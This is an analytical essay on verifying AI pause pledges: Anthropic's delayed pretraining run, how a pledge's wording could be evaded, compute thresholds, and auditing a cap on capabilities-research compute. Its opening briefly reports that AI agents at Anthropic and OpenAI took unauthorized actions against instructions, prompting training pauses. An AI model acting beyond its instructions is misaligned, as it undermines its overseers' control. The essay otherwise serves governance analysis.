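On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to strengthen security and improve the model's alignment, and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some training that summer after their agents acted against instructions. Roon, an AI commentator quoted by Fortune (2026), had urged the companies to pause "proactively" next time.

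The delay stopped only one activity, unlike the outright pause that Amodei opposes. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to a footnote quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Meanwhile, the company is fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and cleaning its pretraining data to improve alignment.

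Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved in recent months. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the new group includes several of the company's most senior capabilities leads. These transfers are probably the best sign that the delay sets Anthropic back, because they take people away from work that could have made up for the lost time.

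IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its safety and security progress by January. Anthropic itself decides whether it is satisfied. It used firmer rules after the summer's incidents, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet exit criteria. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the January start, or at least showed them to METR, someone else could judge whether it had met them.

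Anthropic's safety policy once required it to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls, but Firstpost reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had removed this requirement. The requirement therefore did not oblige Anthropic to make the November delay, and it will not oblige the company to delay training again in a similar case.

### What an outsider can confirm

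Amodei announced the delay on the last day of the month in which training was supposed to begin. The original schedule was private. Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has not named the model or given a public date for the new start. If outsiders knew only that the start had moved from November to January, the delay could be anywhere from 32 days (30 November to 1 January) to 91 days (1 November to 31 January). The stated minimum of "at least six weeks" rules out the shortest delays, but outsiders have to take that figure on trust.

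Readers discussed this problem under a LessWrong forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. An outsider could not easily tell the difference, since the chips would be busy in both cases. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November strengthens that argument, because misleading investors can be illegal. But if the November date was merely optimistic all along, an employee would have little to report.

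METR's embedded team, in place before the original start date, could do much better at checking whether Anthropic really had a run ready for November, since dated plans and chip reservations would show this. Amodei conceded in September that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball (2026), *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Next time, the company could give its evaluator the training schedule before deciding on any delay.

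Outsiders can later use a model's release date as a rough check on when its training began. If Anthropic released a newly pretrained frontier model in early February, training would almost certainly have begun before January, because a large run takes weeks or months. However, customers cannot easily tell a newly pretrained model from an old one with better post-training.

Measurement and secrecy are smaller problems. The scheduler records when each job began, so the start date is far less uncertain than the size of a Soviet nuclear test was. An auditor can confirm that no run started before a certain day without revealing how the company trains its models, although rivals would learn roughly when to expect its next model.

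It is less clear how much the delay reduces danger. It protects against risks from the delayed model but not from the models Anthropic already has, and the company's research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of six weeks, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait to achieve more if the company maintains it.

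This estimate does not necessarily contradict Amodei's "far from all", because Amodei was describing the delay to Anthropic's next model, while Lifland was estimating when AI would reach dangerous capabilities. A count of days also leaves out the benefit of having better security when the model arrives. However, six more weeks of experiments and data cleaning could make the January run more productive than the November one would have been, which is a small overhang.

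### Six ways around an ordinary promise

Suppose a company promises that "we will not start pretraining our next model before 15 January". Six kinds of training would test this wording.

Before a large run, engineers may do a trial run on the full set of chips to find bugs and faulty hardware. The promise seems to allow this, since a trial run is not yet the next model. But if the trial goes well, the company can let it continue. On the 30,000 chips of the earlier examples, at 40% of full speed, a two-day trial uses about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The scheduler log would show whether a trial went on much longer, and the checkpoints would show whether the company later built on the trial's weights.

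The company could also continue pretraining an old model on new data, perhaps after adding layers to make it larger. It would say this was not its "next model", and the ordinary wording probably allows that. The training settings could reveal the continued pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, towards the end of pretraining, and often raise it again to continue. The list of datasets would also show the new data.

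Restarting from a checkpoint is a routine part of training. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3, nearly eight a day. A promise not to start training runs doesn't make clear whether these relaunches count as starts. Counting all of them would prevent a run that began legitimately from recovering after a chip failure, while counting none would let the company revive a run it shelved a year ago. Checkpoint timestamps would help distinguish these cases by showing how long training had stopped.

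The promise does not cover new post-training on an existing base, which can be a large omission. Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold in August while the company studied misalignment. A promise about pretraining would not have required that hold. The scheduler log would show a post-training run of this size. Network traffic would be less informative, because a model attempting tasks in reinforcement learning looks much like one serving customers.

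A company could also train several smaller models in parallel from a shared early checkpoint, each on different subjects, then average their weights or join them as specialist parts of a larger model. The promise might cover the final combination but probably not the separate runs, since none of them is obviously the next model. The groups of chips training the separate models would exchange little data with each other, so they would not look like one large run. Both the code used to combine the models and the checkpoints from the separate runs would reveal what had happened.

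The last case is a run started just before the pause, which the ordinary wording permits even if the run continues throughout. The scheduler log would show when the run started, but it would also show that the company had complied. Setting a cut-off date earlier than the announcement solves this problem. SALT II's cut-off for existing missiles fell seven weeks before the signing, which left no time to rush through more tests.

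### A tighter definition of "start"

Amodei's proposed law would also need a definition, because it would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model. One that deals with all six cases is:

> A company starts a training run when linked training jobs, run by it or on its behalf since the cut-off date, pass a total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Jobs are linked if one uses weights that another produced, or if the company combines the weights they produce.

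A two-day rehearsal stays below the limit, but it counts towards the total if the company keeps its weights and trains them further. Additional pretraining of an old model counts from the cut-off date. If a job is interrupted and relaunched, the total includes the computing before and after the interruption. Models trained separately and later joined have one combined total. A run already under way on the cut-off date also counts, unless the pledge lists it as an exception with a planned size and end date.

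The definition as written includes post-training, so a large update to an existing product could count as starting a training run. A company that wants to continue such updates can exempt named models, but it should set a separate limit on updates to them. Otherwise, it could update an exempt model with a run as large as the one OpenAI suspended and still keep its promise.

The threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ operations is only an example, but whatever threshold is chosen should be well below the size of a frontier run. The 30,000 chips in the rehearsal would reach 5 × 10²⁴ in about five days and would need more than three months to reach 10²⁶. If the auditor knew only that the chips ran at between 30% and 50% of full speed, the estimated time to reach the lower figure would range from about four to six and a half days. That uncertainty would delay the auditor's answer by only a few days, whereas at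 10²⁶ it could leave the answer in doubt.

The definition does not link a new model to older models that only generated some of its training text. Nearly all developers now train on some model-generated text, so counting it would link almost everything a company has ever trained. The new model's own training still counts toward the limit, which restricts how much the company can gain from using such text. Experiments below the limit also remain allowed, and the company can use their results in the run it starts when the pause ends.

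## Restricting the compute used to train a model

A pledge can cap the compute used to train a model, as well as using compute to define when a run starts, as above. A company could then keep training models as long as none of them took more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what models can do. They chose compute because developers can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities in advance.

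### Estimating the total

The usual estimate for pretraining is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under 10²⁶. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the same formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported.

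Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. If the 400 billion parameters were the active eighth of a model with 3.2 trillion parameters, an auditor who used the larger number would overestimate the training compute eightfold.

A verifier can also estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran. The chips in the earlier examples do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of their full speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days, and one with 30,000 would need about 96. The verifier can then compare this estimate with the one based on the model's design. If the design implies 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the chip-hours imply 1.5 × 10²⁶, the company either ran its chips inefficiently or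 left some training out of its declaration.

At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $210 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. One such run would use about 2% of that. If a pause limits only the size of each run, the company can still spend the rest on other runs and experiments, unless it also limits its total research compute.

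### How existing rules count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer then has extra duties but can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in many US bills to that order.

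Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model, but the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. Between 10²² FLOP and the prohibited level, US and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run in writing before it began.

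| | EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | California's SB 53 | MIRI's draft agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models |
| Time to reach it on 100,000 chips | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7 hours, or 42 minutes |
| Post-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Outside the definition of a training run |
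| Failed runs | Probably don't count | Not mentioned | Must each stay below the limit |

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU's count of training compute covers all computing that contributes directly to updating a model's parameters, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). On this wording, a failed run whose weights the developer discards probably doesn't count, because it contributed nothing to the final model's parameters.

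SB 53 counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification together with that of the original training run. MIRI's draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, which includes large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters. Generating text doesn't update parameters, so the definition excludes it, although inspectors would see all the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP, including any generated text.

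It seems reasonable for a company's pause pledge to exclude failed runs, since counting them would penalise bad luck. The company should then have to delete the weights from those runs. Otherwise it could call a run a failure, keep the weights and build on them later.

### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on LessWrong, notes that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. The pledge quoted near the beginning, "we will not start a pretraining run above 10²⁶ FLOP", would therefore have let Anthropic train most of the models it released in 2026.

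According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish argued that much recent progress came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. A rule that relied only on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would miss some very capable models. McCandlish cited the Hugging Face incident as a case that fell outside regulation for this reason, and wanted regulators to also consider models' abilities and the speed of AI-assisted research.

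In February 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick, in a correction quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $3 per chip-hour, $30 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some may well have been, but most of its 2026 models were far more capable and still stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

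McCandlish's statement allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that the run Anthropic postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If his guess about the postponed run is right, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would still block the company's largest planned run. Outsiders have to guess because AI companies generally keep these totals secret for competitive reasons.

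### How fast a fixed threshold loosens

According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It becomes a worse proxy over time because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every 8 months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). They measured how well models predicted text, so their estimate leaves out gains from post-training.

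If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a fixed threshold allows a model that would originally have needed 2^(*t*/*h*) times the threshold compute.

| Halving time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time until the threshold is ten times looser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 47 months |
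| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 27 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times | 13 months |

The four-month row is a hypothetical scenario based on METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In the scenario, training efficiency also improves about twice as fast. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 are equivalent to having about three times as much compute, which is about a year of progress at the eight-month rate.

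Even at the slower of those two rates, a fixed threshold soon stops covering the models it was meant to cover. Biden signed his order 38 months ago. With an eight-month halving time, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP then would need about 4 × 10²⁴ today. To cover the same models, the threshold would have to be about 25 times lower, which is closer to MIRI's limit than to California's.

### Can the threshold come down?

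The obvious response is to lower the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators use 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. At the eight-month rate, a tenfold cut would offset about 27 months of progress. That is a big improvement, but the threshold would still be looser in effect than Biden's was in 2023.

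A pledge can also schedule reductions in the limit. A limit that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and falls by about 8% a month matches an eight-month halving time. MIRI's draft instead has officials change the thresholds. The head of its technical body could change one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

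Governments may find it harder to lower thresholds than to set them, because companies that a lower threshold would newly restrict have a reason to resist it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes made to SB 53 in response to its opponents included removing the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. In Europe, the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, then raised it to 10²³ after a public consultation. California may rely less on the size of training runs in future. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and a power to cap AI's use in designing its own successors.

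A compute limit also has a practical minimum, because small training runs are hard to detect. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips about 29 days, and many more organisations have 1,000 chips than have 100,000. The monitoring that Baker and colleagues propose, for thousands of chips running for several months, would miss it. backslashN therefore called McCandlish's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because a run too small to monitor might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is hard to hide.

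The objection applies much more strongly to a limit meant to last for decades than to one company's six-month pause. The company knows how much compute its best model took and can promise to stay below a fraction of that, such as half. At the eight-month rate, six months of progress would make compute about 1.7 times as effective, so even a run at that limit on the last day should produce a pretrained model slightly weaker than the company's current best. At the four-month rate, the company would have to choose about a third. But a relative limit gives more room to companies that used compute wastefully in the past, so rivals may prefer a common number.

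### What to count, and what it costs

A company can try to keep its reported total below any compute limit, most simply by splitting a training run into pieces. Including the compute used to train a model's predecessors prevents this, but the total then grows with each round of further training. If a company used 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain its main product, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all later improvements and security fixes combined.

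A separate allowance for further training avoids this problem. MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models is one example, though it appears to apply to each run, so successive runs could add up to more if inspectors approved them. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), which did not become law, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning passed a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million at market prices. At $3 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dollar limit loosens whenever computing gets cheaper, even if algorithms don't improve.

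If a developer spreads a training run over several data centres, some of them rented, no single site's records show the total. A company's pledge can count compute by model instead of by site, but the auditor then needs records from every cloud provider the company uses. An international agreement also has to address undeclared sites. MIRI's draft would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. It would treat chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had fast enough connections or were networked to work together. At the rate used above, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a developer evading the rule would need to coordinate some 60 such clusters to finish in a month. The drawback is that the rule would apply to anyone with about $500,000 worth of chips.

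Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to count fairly. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the first example generates 5 trillion tokens to train a smaller model. Generating those tokens takes two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the small model's own training takes 10²⁵ FLOP, the total for both steps is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the compute used to train the larger model raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU guidelines include the larger model's training compute.

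This choice could affect how to read McCandlish's figures. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 may be partly distilled from the larger Mythos 5, in which case the broader count might put it above 10²⁶ FLOP. But the broader count also attributes a huge amount of compute to a harmless model that took little to train, and a company that imitates a competitor's model rarely knows how much compute the competitor used. A reasonable compromise is to add the larger model's training compute only when the developer deliberately trained the new model to imitate it, which the code and the list of datasets should show. A little model-written text in the training data would not trigger the rule. A small model usually doesn't surpass the one it imitates, so distillation probably does more to spread existing capabilities than to advance the frontier.

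The choice of number format can also shrink the reported total. Chips can usually calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones. A company that performed 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit could convert them into "16-bit equivalents" and report 5 × 10²⁵. MIRI's draft prevents this by using the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

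Under either rule, an auditor who estimates compute from chip-hours needs to know which number format the company used, which requires looking at its code. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The same chip-hours could therefore represent totals that differ by that factor. Not knowing whether the chips ran at 30% or 50% of full speed creates much less uncertainty.

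A pledge that counts only pretraining also leaves a serious gap, because a company can stop pretraining early and put more work into reinforcement learning. Models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code through reinforcement learning, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Counting post-training closes the gap only if the count includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts at its tasks. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the company trains it on the best 2 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the training takes 4.8 × 10²⁴, so a company that reported only the training would leave out more than 60% of the total. The auditor would have to separate these attempts from ordinary customer use, which looks similar on the network.

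A limit on training compute doesn't stop a company from giving a finished model more computing time for each task, or better tools and instructions. MIRI's draft explicitly excludes prompting from the training methods it regulates, because prompting doesn't change a model's parameters. If such use counted toward the training total, the total would grow with every customer question, and a popular model would eventually exceed any limit. To restrict such use, a company would need to make a separate promise about how it uses its existing models.

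## Restricting the compute a company spends on research

A limit on the size of each training run leaves most of a developer's research unrestricted. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies use most of their research compute outside the final run, on experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models they never release. To slow that work, a pledge can limit how much of its compute a company uses to make models more capable.

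In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed a limit of this kind. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish regular accounts of how they use their compute, called verified compute allocation disclosures, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then shift compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Dean and Larsen published their plan quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

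### From a log of jobs to published shares

The company first logs every job its chips run and the chip-hours each job uses. For a research job, the log includes the scheduler's usual details, the code and the datasets. It also links the job to any other jobs or AI agents it started and to any agent that started it. Without these links, a small, harmless-looking job could start a large one unnoticed. For customer use, the log includes the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the company does not keep what the customer sends.

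The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. This conversion can greatly change research's measured share of compute. Suppose a company has 85,000 older chips that serve customers and 5,000 new ones that do research, each three times as powerful as an old one. Research takes 5.6% of the chip-hours but 15% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios.

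Next, AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that makes models more able, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and using models inside the company to help with any of these. The result is a short list of shares, which the company might publish every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give two made-up examples:

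| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

The capabilities share is the sum of the top two rows, so it falls from 66% to 20%. The 66% starting share looks realistic. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed compute costs of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). This is only a rough check, because the filing reports costs in dollars rather than chip-hours, and research and development includes safety work.

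Each disclosure would also include an error estimate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as a company's financial reports. Anthropic's filing shows that a coarse version of the split can already appear there. Executives could still lie, and staff could hide projects from them, but a chief executive who is liable for the figures has a strong reason to have them checked internally first.

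### A 15% cap from January

The proposed cap on the capabilities share is 15%, starting in January 2027. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that it would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve their own successors. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

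The estimate depends on when the explosion would otherwise come and on how much research slows when it has less compute. The group is unsure about the timing. In August its members' median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030. For the effect of compute, a simple model gives a sense of scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

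software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Cutting the capabilities share from 66% to 15% leaves capabilities research with 23% of its former compute. If labour stays the same, progress continues at about 51% of its former speed (0.23^0.45), and the company takes about two years to fall one year behind where it would have been. But much of the labour now comes from AI agents, which also run on the capped compute. If labour fell by as much as compute, progress would drop to 23% of its former speed, and the company would fall a year behind in about 16 months. A one-year delay is therefore plausible if the cap lasts between one and a half and two years. The formula leaves out how stronger models speed up later research. Including this effect would make the delay longer.

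Tadepalli's main argument also favours restricting research compute. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli replies that a company has good reason to give its researchers more compute as they become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. If so, compute drives more of the progress than METR's figure suggests, and restricting it should slow progress more.

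A percentage cap allows more research compute as a company's total compute grows, while a cap in chip-hours does not. Anthropic's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You. If a company's compute quadruples in a year, 15% of the new total is 60% of the old one. After about 13 months, its capabilities research would be using as much compute as before the cap. With threefold growth, this would take about 16 months. The company would still be well behind where it would have been without a cap, but the 15% limit would not keep research compute below today's level. The drafter can fix this by adding a ceiling in chip-hours.

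### Why other pledges need the same accounts

Dean and Larsen think the disclosures are useful even to people who dislike the cap. Any rule that slows development has to reduce an input, such as compute or labour, or make the company use its inputs less efficiently. Either way, checking the rule requires an account of how the company uses all its chips.

Lifland gives the example of a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own research. To check compliance, an auditor has to look for hidden chips and for research done through public products, tell internal jobs from customer ones, and confirm that no internal job is running the restricted model. A rule that inspectors must approve each training run requires the same accounts of chip use, to show that no chips are training without approval. Even a promise to keep monitoring software on is worth little if the company can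 turn it off on chips that nobody is watching.

This seems right for most of the units, although some need less accurate accounts than others. An auditor checking that no run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP only has to account for large blocks of chips, while one checking a 15% share has to sort thousands of small jobs correctly. A company could build the log for a promise that is easier to check and tighten the promise later.

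### What a declared 15% could hide

Dean and Larsen list seven attacks on their own scheme, five of which concern the log itself. A company can falsify a log by leaving out jobs, understating their hours or recording them as something else. The best defence is again to compare the declared total with what the chips could have done, since any hours missing from one category must appear in another. The auditor can then pick a customer job and use the links between jobs to trace it back to a paying customer. Research disguised as work for a customer with zero data retention is harder to detect because it leaves no transcript to read, but an auditor could still check whether the customer exists and paid the bill.

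Dean and Larsen worry more about the remaining two attacks, using outside compute and misclassifying research, because neither requires anyone to lie. A team under pressure to keep its numbers down will naturally hire a contractor to carry out its project or describe the project as safety work. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in each disclosure that they are doing neither. To detect outside compute, an auditor can also check payments to cloud providers, data suppliers and other AI companies.

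To catch misclassified capabilities research, they propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each uses. If a tenth of that compute goes to misclassified projects, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only a twentieth does, the chance is 79%. But somebody still has to recognise a misclassified project from its description, which the company probably wrote.

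Consider a company with computing power equal to 100,000 standard chips. It declares 15% for capabilities, 60% for customers, 10% for misuse classifiers, 8% for other research and 7% idle. The auditor misses three things:

| What the auditor misses | Chips it adds to capabilities work | True share so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 15% |
| A quarter of the "other research" improves the company's models | 2,000 | 17% |
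| The company trains on the results of 5% of its customer work | 3,000 | 20% |
| A contractor runs experiments for the company on 5,000 chips of its own | 5,000 | 23.8% |

The contractor's chips add to both the capabilities work and the total, so the last figure is 25,000 out of 105,000. Customer work counts here because a model doing customers' tasks produces much the same material as one attempting tasks in reinforcement learning. The company therefore gets training data from work logged as ordinary sales. A cap increases the amount of data available this way, since it pushes compute towards customers. The auditor can check for this by comparing customer transcripts with the datasets listed for each training job.

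Dean and Larsen argue that extra audit measures could keep the error to "~6%", even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is a prediction rather than the result of an audit. Their summary does not specify whether it means 6% of the declared figure, in which case a declared 15% could really be 15.9%, or six percentage points of all the company's compute, in which case it could be 21%. To be safe, a drafter should assume the second reading, which also seems more natural because the hidden work could come from any category. The 6% presumably already covers misfiled projects and outside compute, so it should not be added to the figures in the table. In the example, the auditor would have to find about three of the nearly nine missing percentage points to keep the error to six.

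An error of six percentage points would not ruin the slowdown, because even at 23.8% the company is doing far less capabilities research than it did at 66%. The error matters much more for judging whether the company kept its promise. With a cap of 15%, the company would have to declare 9% to prove it was under the cap, and an auditor would have to measure 21% to be sure of a breach. The problem gets worse as the cap gets tighter, and with a cap of 5% the error would be larger than the whole allowance.

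A company could also use idle chips to get around the limit, which is simpler and requires no concealment. If idle chips count toward the total, a company at its 15% limit can install 20,000 more chips, leave them switched off and use 3,000 of its existing ones for extra research. Excluding idle chips from the total prevents this, because the company's declared share would then rise from 15% to 16.1%.

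### "Capabilities" has no crisp definition

The proposal assumes that people can agree on which work counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of the term and that there are many edge cases. For example, if a team finds a way to stop a model from cheating on its training tasks, the model becomes safer, but it also learns to do the tasks properly, which makes it more useful to customers and better at research. This ambiguity is the proposal's most serious weakness because better logs or stricter auditors would not fix it.

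The paper's reply is that the exact definition isn't very important, as long as a company cannot use its other internal compute to greatly improve capabilities. The definition also leans towards counting too much. Any job with a positive effect on capabilities counts, including the cheating project above.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, develop this approach. They want a definition that ensures cuts to capabilities compute slow progress, still works when companies relabel their activities, and lets reasonable experts agree on most cases. Counting everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements. They allow exceptions anyway, partly so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety and partly because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. They would rather count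 harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they ignore activities that use little compute. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

The reply is fairly strong for a cap, and stronger than it would be for a ban, because a company that loses an argument about a borderline project can still continue the project within the 15%. Each decision therefore matters less to the company, which makes a strict auditor easier to accept.

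It is weaker in two other respects. Whether a project will greatly improve capabilities is a prediction, and researchers often run an experiment because they do not know what it will show. Ignoring small jobs is also risky, because an experiment that uses little compute can produce a valuable idea. Counting too much can also hold back some safety research. Work that helps with both safety and capabilities has to compete for the same 15% as work that only helps with capabilities, and a company in a race may well drop the work that helps with both.

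A pledge can at least settle in advance who has to prove what:

> In each two-week period, capabilities work will account for no more than 15% of the computing power used by us or on our behalf. Every job counts as capabilities work unless it belongs to a category on the attached list. The auditor decides doubtful cases.

### Publishing research instead of sorting it

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier plan from the same group, proposed minimum shares of compute rather than a cap. For example, a company would use at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5% free for capabilities work. This was meant to spare auditors from deciding whether a project was really about safety, since they would only have to check that the company had published it. A company that used the safety share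 for capabilities research would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with every competitor.

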